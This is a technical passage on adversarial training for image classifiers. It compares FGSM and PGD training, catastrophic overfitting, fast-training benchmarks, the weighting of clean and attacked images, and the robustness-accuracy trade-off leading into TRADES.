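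The slope is negative everywhere to the left of δ = −0.088, so any start in that region leads to δ = −1, whether the attack takes one full-size step or many small ones. A uniform random start falls there with probability 0.912/2, or about 46%. If the loss surface stayed the same over ten passes through the data, each with a new random start, the chance of missing the true maximum every time would be about 0.2%. Mądry and colleagues use this argument to justify only one random start per update, since the next pass brings another.

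In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the same idea became a new one-step attack. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by ε/2, computes the gradient there, and uses the other half of the budget for an FGSM-style step. This raised the error rate of Kurakin's network from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move managed only 58.3%, so a random first move was more useful than following the network's own gradient. (On a second adversarially trained network, an Inception ResNet, the two-step attack was the stronger one.)

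An MNIST network trained on random-step examples classified more than 90% of such examples correctly but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates training examples by attacking either the current network or one of a few fixed, already trained networks, chosen at random. The network in training can't weaken a perturbation computed on a fixed network, because its weights don't affect it. For the Inception ResNet, the error rate under the worst of 20 transfer attacks was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after ordinary one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training, while the clean error rate rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. Ensemble training also ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, but the attacks there were prepared without access to the network. Against a white-box attacker who used several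 steps or a random first step, it was about as weak as ordinary one-step training.

### Mądry's recipe

Mądry and colleagues used a stronger inner attack and trained only on the adversarial examples it produced (w = 1). For MNIST, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they took the seven steps described above with ε = 8/255 and trained a residual network ten times the usual width.

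| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Unlike Kurakin's network, the 2017 networks withstood attacks with more steps than their training had used. Their accuracy still fell as the attack got stronger, so each figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also considerably lower than the 95.2% that the same network reached with ordinary training.

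Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, so robustness to PGD should carry over to other such attacks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima, far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but with almost the same loss. The loss surfaces evidently didn't resemble the one-dimensional example, whose two peaks differ by a factor of six. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

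Madry et al. also trained networks on FGSM examples for comparison. At large ε, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. At small ε, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same examples as PGD, so one step was adequate.

### Why multi-step training had failed before

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but they report that it gave no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues got the opposite result, though on smaller datasets, with a random start and without clean images in the loss. Kurakin and colleagues describe their attempt in a few sentences and give no accuracy figures, so why it failed has to be inferred from later experiments.

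A network can be trained to resist multi-step attacks on ImageNet. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer residual network on 30-step PGD examples at ε = 16, the budget at which Kurakin's one-step network had scored 1.5%. Training on adversarial examples alone gave 39.2% accuracy under a PGD attack with 2,000 steps toward a randomly chosen wrong class. Forcing a particular wrong class is harder for an attacker than causing any error at all, so the figure somewhat overstates the network's robustness.

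When Xie and Yuille gave clean and adversarial images equal weight (w = 50%), accuracy under the same attack dropped to 20.9% and was still falling as the attack took more steps. They traced most of this drop to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images shared each batch and its statistics, as Kurakin and colleagues had recommended. But the two groups produce signals with different averages and spreads inside the network, so statistics computed over a mixed batch fit neither group well. With separate normalisation layers for each group, mixed training reached 38.3%, nearly as much as training without clean images. That figure comes from using the adversarial layers at test time, when someone has to choose which set to use without knowing whether an image has been attacked.

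A network's capacity also affects how well adversarial training works. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate. Xie and Yuille found that robustness kept improving as they added layers, up to 638, far beyond the depth at which clean accuracy levels off.

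The random start seems a less likely cause. It makes the attack work in the one-dimensional case, but Xie and Yuille began a fifth of their training attacks from the clean image and still succeeded. The most likely causes are the low weight on adversarial images in Kurakin's standard setting (w = 23%) and the shared batch statistics, but neither is certain. Even Xie and Yuille's network with shared statistics did far better than 1.5%, though against a different attack, and their set-up also differed from Kurakin's in network, weight, number of steps and starting point.

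### Making PGD training cheaper

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels, which ordinary training doesn't use, with almost no extra computation. Their "free" training updates the weights with the first gradient and the perturbation with the second, in the same pass. To let the perturbation build up, it trains on each batch m times in a row, and it divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total computation the same. Each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

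With each batch replayed eight times (m = 8) on CIFAR-10, the network reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, after 785 minutes of training. The network trained with 7-step PGD reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Accuracy under attack fell to 33.9% with two replays and was slightly lower with ten than with eight, and ten replays also lowered clean accuracy.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbations don't start at zero. They went back to FGSM, gave it a uniform random start anywhere within the budget, and clipped the result. This needs two passes per update, one for the attack and one for the weights. They trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

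| Inner attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

All five runs used the same general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Wong and colleagues call their one-step method as effective as PGD training, which is true if it is compared with Mądry's original result of 45.8%. But PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than one-step training, though it was much slower. That gap mattered less than the two zeros in the table.

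### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues coined the term catastrophic overfitting for a network's sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%.

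This looks like Tramèr's degenerate solution appearing suddenly. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same separation in a wide residual network. The FGSM and PGD losses match early in FGSM training, then diverge as gradient masking begins. Under PGD training, they stay close throughout.

Plain FGSM always moves each pixel to the edge of its range, but this lack of variety does no harm by itself. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD to do the same, it reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD. This result counts against the explanation of Wong and colleagues, who thought that a random start helps by making the training examples more diverse.

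Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation smaller. With step size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8 and α = 10, the formula gives a change of 7.1, and a shorter step depends less on the linear approximation. If this is why the random start helps, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do equally well. With each run stopped before any collapse, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. The formula also fits the last zero in Wong's FGSM results, where α = 16 gives a change of exactly 8, as large as with no random start.

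Shortening the step with a random start only postpones the collapse in robust accuracy, which returns with larger perturbation budgets or longer training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

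Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to the loss function becoming less linear around the training images. They measured the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. The cosine dropped sharply during the collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at larger perturbation budgets, but computing the penalty takes extra passes through the network.

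*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start works because it helps the model recover after a collapse. In its experiments, plain FGSM training stayed robust throughout if each collapse was followed by a few batches of PGD training, while training with a random start alone collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This is consistent with the linearity account, since a collapse is easier to reverse if the attack can still find harmful perturbations.

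### Where cheap training stands in 2026

The many later fixes are hard to compare because their inventors used different networks and training schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same small residual networks with more than twenty methods, using a common procedure, no extra data and three runs per method. The table gives each method's accuracy at the end of training under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs.

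| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% ± 0.2 | 19.8% ± 0.2 | 117 |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% ± 0.1 | 19.9% ± 0.1 | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% ± 3.3 | 10.2% ± 0.4 | 49 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% ± 0.1 | 17.9% ± 0.2 | 94 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 | 16.3% ± 0.7 | 32 |
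| FGSM, zero start | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% ± 0.5 | 14.9% ± 3.8 | 33 |

The best one-step methods now come within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 in well under half the time. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped design, removes label information from the inner attack and stays close to PGD on all three datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between predictions on nearby inputs, does equally well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on the harder datasets. Plain FGSM scores well above zero only because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before its robustness collapsed. Stopping early is therefore a partial remedy, but it requires running PGD during training to know when to stop.

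Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose a warning that takes less computation. They compare the gradient used by the attack with the gradient at the finished adversarial image, which is already computed for the weight update. In one FGSM run, the cosine similarity between the two began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

They also describe the collapse in more detail. A network trained at a fixed ε of 8/255 could resist FGSM steps of 6/255 and yet fail badly at 2/255, a much smaller change. The training had lowered the loss around the points where the attack landed and left a region of high loss between them and the clean image. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, and their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to avoid it:

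α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

Here v is a running estimate of how much of the original slope remains after the attack step. If the loss is linear, v = 1 and the step is at its maximum, 2ε. If half the slope remains, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If none remains, it is about 5/255. SORA then draws each pixel's actual step at random between 0 and α*.

On PathMNIST, a set of biomedical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, an earlier method that adds stronger random noise before its single step, reached only 1.9%, although it scores 47.8% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. The gap was smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%. SORA's step-size rule seemed to matter more than its random draws in Teymourian and colleagues' own test on PathMNIST, although they stress the importance of varied perturbations. Accuracy under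 10-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without the step-size rule, but only to 45.4% without the random draws.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested which images trigger the collapse. They sorted each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence in its answer and doubled ε to 16/255 for one group at a time. Doubling ε for the high-confidence images did not cause the collapse, but doubling it for the low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified, did. Their method therefore sets ε separately for each image, from 4/255 for the least confident to 12/255 for the most, and changes the target labels for images the network misclassifies.

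The method reached 60.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10, four points more than the best earlier one-step method in the comparison, but both scored 48.1% under AutoAttack. The gain is therefore specific to PGD and similar attacks, and some of it may come from gradients becoming less useful to the attacker.

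## What changing the weight does

Kurakin and colleagues settled on k = 16 adversarial images in a batch of 32 after training their ImageNet network with k set to 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32. They tested each version with the same one-step attack that had produced its training examples. They don't give λ for these runs in their appendix. If it stayed at 0.3, as in the main experiments, the adversarial share w ran from 4% to 100%.

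| Adversarial images per batch (k) | w if λ = 0.3 | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few adversarial images in each batch. Four per batch more than doubled accuracy at ε = 16, with no measurable loss on clean images (a difference of 0.1 points is within sampling error for the 50,000-image validation set). Going from 16 to 32 adversarial images per batch raised accuracy at ε = 16 by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

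The sweep shows how much clean accuracy the network loses at each adversarial share and how quickly it learns to handle this particular attack, but it can't rank the shares by robustness. The network with w = 23% scored 1.5% at ε = 16 against a many-step attack, so most of its 75% was specific to one-step attacks. A larger share might only have taught the network to mask its gradients better. The sweep also changes more than the weight, since each added adversarial image replaces a clean one.

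### Mixed and purely adversarial losses under PGD

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of loss under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 as part of testing their method, TRADES.

| Training loss | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, after Kurakin | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Adversarial only, Mądry's network | 87.30% | 47.04% |
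| Adversarial only, Zhang's own run | 85.49% | 47.66% |

The purely adversarial loss seems to do better on both counts, but differences in the settings complicate the comparison. Zhang and colleagues first trained the mixed loss with FGSM, found that this gave no defence against multi-step attacks, and replaced FGSM with 10-step PGD. The 45.89% therefore comes from training with Kurakin's loss but a much stronger inner attack than Kurakin used. They don't report the mixing weight. They also seem to have taken the figures for Mądry's network from an earlier evaluation, so the fairer comparison is with their own run of Mądry's method.

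In that comparison, clean accuracy is about equal and the mixed loss is 1.8 points less robust. I would call this a small disadvantage at most, because these are single runs on 10,000 test images, where sampling error alone is about half a point. I find it more surprising that the clean term didn't improve clean accuracy.

The disadvantage was far larger on ImageNet, where Xie and Yuille found that a model trained on an equal mix was only about half as robust as one trained on adversarial images alone. They also removed the clean images in steps of 20%, and robustness was highest when none remained.

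A small experiment on MNIST gave the opposite result. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The attack used in training took one gradient step and added random noise. With adversarial images only, the network scored 84% on clean digits and 58% under a 50-step attack with an L2 budget of 2. With half clean and half adversarial images, it scored 96% and 67%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy when the attack may leave an image unchanged, so a network that has trouble learning the digits can gain little robustness. Clean images probably helped by making the task easier to learn.

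Hou and Liu (2026) ran the most detailed recent sweep in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They drew clean images with probability 20%, 33%, 43% or 50% and divided the rest evenly among budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| w | Small network, clean | Small network, robust | Wide network, clean | Wide network, robust |
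|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.1% | 43.5% | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| 67% | 92.8% | 44.9% | 94.6% | 46.6% |
| 57% | 93.9% | 45.2% | 94.4% | 45.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 44.2% | 94.9% | 43.7% |

For the wide network, lowering w from 80% to 50% raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and reduced robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The small network's robust accuracy showed no steady trend. On CIFAR-100, the small network gained 4.2 points of clean accuracy over the same range, while its robust accuracy stayed near 18%.

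These networks have an unusual advantage because they take the attack size as an extra input. The clean score comes from a network set for no attack, and the robust score from the same network set for 8/255. When Hou and Liu kept the small network set for 8/255 in both tests, its clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 87.4%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for ordinary adversarial training, although it had scored higher under PGD. The robustness figures in the table may therefore be too high, and a stronger attack could change their order.

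### Why the two accuracies can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also weak features, say 100 of them, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6.

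Each weak feature predicts the label only weakly, but the average of all 100 is much more reliable. The average has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, so zero is three standard deviations from the mean, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.6 toward the wrong class, the mean becomes −0.3y and accuracy drops to 0.13%.

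The strong feature, by contrast, keeps its sign, because a change of 0.6 moves it from 1 to 0.4 at worst. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Suppose the trainer has to choose between these two classifiers by their weighted error, (1 − w) × clean error + w × robust error. For the average of the weak features this is

(1 − w) × 0.0013 + w × 0.9987

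and for the strong feature it is 0.05 whatever w is. The two are equal at w = 4.9%. Below that the trainer prefers the weak features and above it the strong one. Every share from 5% to 100% gives the same classifier, so a trainer who lowers w from 100% to 10% in the hope of better clean accuracy gets nothing.

A classifier that uses both kinds of feature still faces the conflict. When an input's strong feature points to +1 but its weak features look like those of class −1, it could be a clean example of class −1, since the strong feature is misleading in 5% of clean examples. It could also be an attacked example of class +1, since the strong feature is correct in 95% of attacked examples. The attack makes the two indistinguishable, so the classifier has to give them the same answer, and each point of clean accuracy it gains on such inputs lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and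 colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this problem. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, or 76% when it is 96%.

More data can't help here, because the overlap is part of the problem itself. Photographs may or may not resemble this problem. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on full image datasets, clean accuracy fell as the perturbation budget in training grew, even when the batches included clean images.

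### What a weighted sum can reach

In linear regression, the solution changes gradually with the weight, rather than jumping as the classifier in the last example does. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the exact curve of best possible trade-offs between clean and adversarial loss, assuming unlimited data and computation. Each point on the curve minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

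One input is enough to see how this works. Let x follow a standard normal distribution and let y be x plus noise with variance 1. The model predicts θx, and the attacker may shift x by up to 0.5. The best attack pushes the prediction away from y by 0.5|θ|, so the squared loss grows from (y − θx)² to (|y − θx| + 0.5|θ|)². The averages are

clean loss: s² = (1 − θ)² + 1

adversarial loss: s² + 0.80|θ|s + 0.25θ²

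where 0.80 is √(2/π), the average size of a standard normal variable. Minimising the weighted sum gives:

| w | Best θ | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 23% | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 100% | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

A smaller θ makes the prediction less sensitive to x, which protects it from the attacker but also makes it less accurate. At w = 50%, the model achieves about 80% of the possible reduction in adversarial loss with 30% of the full increase in clean loss. Raising w further brings diminishing returns, much as in Kurakin's sweep. Without the noise in y, there would be no tradeoff, because both losses would be lowest at θ = 1.

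Minimizing the weighted sum at different weights gives every best compromise here because both losses are convex in θ, meaning their graphs curve upward everywhere. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the same property for an attacker who can shift the whole data distribution, and finds that the position of the tradeoff curve depends on how strongly the features correlate.

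Neural networks offer no such guarantee, and a trade-off curve that isn't convex can have dents which a weighted sum skips. Suppose training could produce only these three networks:

| Network | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% |
| B | 15% | 40% |
| C | 12% | 52% |

C is a reasonable choice for someone who can't accept a clean error above 12%, since neither A nor B beats it on both clean and robust error. But C doesn't have the lowest weighted error at any value of w. A has the lowest when w is below one third, and B does when w is above one third. At exactly one third, A and B tie at 23.3%, while C has 25.3%. To get C, the trainer would have to minimise the robust error under a limit on the clean error.

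Combining A and B avoids the dent. Randomly using B for 70% of inputs and A for the rest gives a clean error of 12% and a robust error of at most 46%, provided the attacker can't predict which network will answer. Log loss doesn't require randomness, because if a model averages the raw class scores of two networks, its worst-case log loss on an image is no higher than the average of theirs. A large enough network could compute that average internally, so in principle the curve of losses for such a network has no dents. Training may still fail to find that network, and the curve of accuracies can have dents even where the curve of losses has none.

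### When the two gradients disagree

Each training update follows a weighted sum of two gradients, (1 − w) times the clean gradient plus w times the adversarial gradient. The two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, because a small gradient descent step on either loss alone then raises the other.

The problem with strong and weak features shows how severe this can be. Take a linear classifier with logistic loss whose weights are all positive but still close to zero. It gives every example a probability of about one half, so the average gradient for each weight is −½ times the average product of feature and label. On clean examples this is −0.45 for the strong feature and −0.15 for each weak one. On attacked examples it is −0.15 for the strong feature and +0.15 for each weak one. Gradient descent on either loss therefore increases the weight on the strong feature, but the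 clean loss pushes all 100 weak weights up and the adversarial loss pushes them down. The cosine between the two gradients is −0.92, so they point in almost opposite directions.

With w = 50%, the weak features cancel out and only the weight on the strong feature grows, which lowers both losses. With w = 23%, the weights on the weak features grow too, and a small step lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss. In this first update, the weak features balance at w = 50%, whereas they balanced at 4.9% when the trainer counted errors. So the effect of a given w depends on the loss function and the stage of training. As the classifier becomes confident on clean examples, their gradients shrink, and the attacked examples gain influence even if w stays the same.

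*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) describes a related conflict, in which learning a new feature can lower clean error but raise robust error. In its model, 60% of images show two features that identify the class, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. A network that has learnt only the first feature misclassifies the images that show only the second, so learning the second lowers its clean error by 0.20. But a newly learnt feature is easy to attack, and with the paper's illustrative values, robust error rises by about 0.15.

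Learning the second feature would therefore not lower a purely adversarial loss. On these numbers, it would lower a mixed loss whenever w is below about 58%. That could explain why clean images help some networks, as they did on MNIST, though the calculation depends heavily on the chosen values. Zhou and Pei's own remedy is to guide adversarial training with a model trained on clean images.

### The case that data are the problem

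In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into image recognition. Researchers choose perturbation budgets so that people hardly notice the changes, which makes people both accurate and robust classifiers. Such a classifier therefore exists, and neural networks are flexible enough to represent very complex functions. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images.

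They also showed that adversarial training can harm clean accuracy when a perfect rule exists. Suppose y is the sum of the first and third of three features, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The training set holds one example, (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), where y is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 1).

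The added example halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second, which had been correct. If the features are independent with mean zero, and the second has nine times the variance of the first, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to ¼ + 9 × ¼ = 2.5. Another example that determines the second weight, such as (0, 1, 0) with y = 0, would bring the error to zero. The error rose because there were too few examples and the learner has a bias toward small weights.

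Their remedy, robust self-training, labels unlabelled inputs with the predictions of a model trained on clean data, then uses these inputs to keep the robust model's predictions close to that model's. They proved that in linear regression without noise, this achieves the best possible robust error without raising the clean error. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it lowered both errors compared with ordinary adversarial training at every labelled-set size they tested.

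Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the argument from human vision. People score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is possible, but not that a robust model can match the accuracy of the best models.

The measurements also leave open whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when data were plentiful. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap narrow with more data. Extrapolating either trend to unlimited data seems risky. But the improvement from unlabelled images is hard to explain if the whole loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable, so at least part of that loss probably comes from limited data.

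### How batch normalisation distorts the comparison

Any test of the adversarial share on a network with batch normalisation may also measure the effect of normalising clean and attacked images together. Suppose that a signal inside the network has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.66. After normalisation, neither group has the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The clean signals have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and the attacked signals have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21.

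The mismatch also depends on how much of the batch is attacked. If only a quarter were attacked, the overall standard deviation would be 1.39. A sweep over k, like Kurakin's, therefore changes the normalisation along with the weight, and some of the drop in clean accuracy at k = 32 may come from statistics computed entirely on attacked images. Changing λ with k fixed would avoid this.

Xie and Yuille measured the differences in a trained network and found that attacked images did produce larger means and variances. They borrowed separate normalisation layers from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which adds a set of these layers for each additional source of training images and shares the rest of the network. With the clean layers switched on, the mixed-trained network reached 79.3% on clean ImageNet images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained on clean images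 alone. With the adversarial layers, it was nearly as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images.

So the same filters can serve both purposes. But no single classifier achieved both scores, because someone must choose between the two sets of batch normalisation layers, and an attacker who knows about the clean layers would naturally target them. Removing batch normalisation, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes, avoids the choice, and so does using group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image.

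### Schedules, learned weights and weights per image

The weight w can change during training. Kurakin's main runs followed a simple schedule, starting with clean images alone. A schedule can also compensate for the drift in the gradients' influence, but someone has to decide how w should change.

The training algorithm cannot learn a useful w by minimising the same mixed loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to w is the adversarial loss minus the clean loss. A working attack makes this difference positive, so gradient descent lowers w to zero, which leaves ordinary training. Maximising over w instead gives w = 1, which is Mądry's objective.

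A learned weight therefore needs a separate goal, such as a limit c on the clean loss. The trainer minimises

adversarial loss + λ × (clean loss − c)

over the network's weights, and raises λ whenever the clean loss exceeds c. On the common scale w = 1/(1 + λ). Suppose λ is 0.5, so that w = 67%, and the clean loss is 0.6 with a limit of 0.4. Adding the excess to λ gives 0.7, and w falls to 59%. The trainer now chooses an acceptable clean loss instead of a weight, which is easier to interpret. The trade-off itself remains.

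Weights can also differ between images, and researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower them for images near the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list two earlier methods that emphasise these images and three that reduce their weight or perturbation. They then tested how much these images matter, using a small residual network on CIFAR-10. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary image if a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could change its predicted class.

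Shrinking the training perturbations of these boundary images to 0.8/255, or removing them, hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable perturbation size improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images severely reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary images mostly complicate the decision boundary without any benefit.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Ye and colleagues, who succeeded while attacking only a selected quarter of each batch. The way the images were chosen may partly explain the difference. Ye and colleagues drew their quarter at random, favouring images with small margins and including misclassified ones, whereas Wang's boundary images are all correctly classified and extremely close to a change of class. Ye and colleagues also tried selecting images whose clean gradients agreed with the batch's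 average gradient. That gave 73.5% clean accuracy and 32.2% under 40-step PGD, only about two points better on each than a random quarter, which suggests that a plausible measure of an image's importance can be nearly useless. None of these selection results on CIFAR-10 come from an attack stronger than PGD.

The weight, whatever its form, affects which network training produces, but only among those that the data, architecture and inner attack make possible. It can't make up for a weak attack. The plain FGSM training of Wong and colleagues gave adversarial examples all the weight, and the network still ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Trainers should therefore fix the inner attack and the normalisation before varying w, and judge each setting by a stronger attack than the one used in training.

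## Penalising disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions

The mixed loss penalises wrong labels on both the clean image and its attacked copy. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow observed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) that nothing in that loss links the two images. The network learns that a photograph and its attacked copy both show a cat, but not that the copy is closer to that photograph than to any other picture of a cat. Other methods keep the label loss on the clean image and replace the second label loss with a penalty for predicting something different on the copy. TRADES is the best known of these, and Zhang and colleagues derived it by splitting the robust error into two parts.

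### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the clean image, or because it was right but so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change flips its answer. Zhang and colleagues call the shares of such images the natural error and the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

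A network with 85% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 28%.

Reducing either the natural error or the boundary error can increase the other. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the attacker can move it by up to ε = 0.1, and the correct class alternates across ten stripes of width 0.1. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every input lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A constant classifier, which gives the same answer everywhere, is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. If the boundary error is multiplied by β and added to the natural error, the total is β for the striped classifier and 0.5 for the constant one. Training therefore favours the striped classifier when β is below 0.5 and the constant one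 when β is above 0.5.

Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each error with a smooth quantity that is never smaller. Take two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and let the sign of the score f(x) be the network's answer. A loss such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is always positive, and it is at least 1 when a is zero or negative. A mistake makes f(x)·y negative, so the average of φ(f(x)·y) is at least as large as the natural error. (The theorem itself uses a refined version, which compares the error and the loss with the lowest values any classifier could reach.)

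The boundary error takes three steps:

boundary error

≤ the share of all images that a permitted change can push across the boundary

= the average of a quantity that is 1 if some permitted x′ makes f(x)·f(x′) negative, and 0 otherwise

≤ the average of the maximum over x′ of φ(β · f(x) · f(x′))

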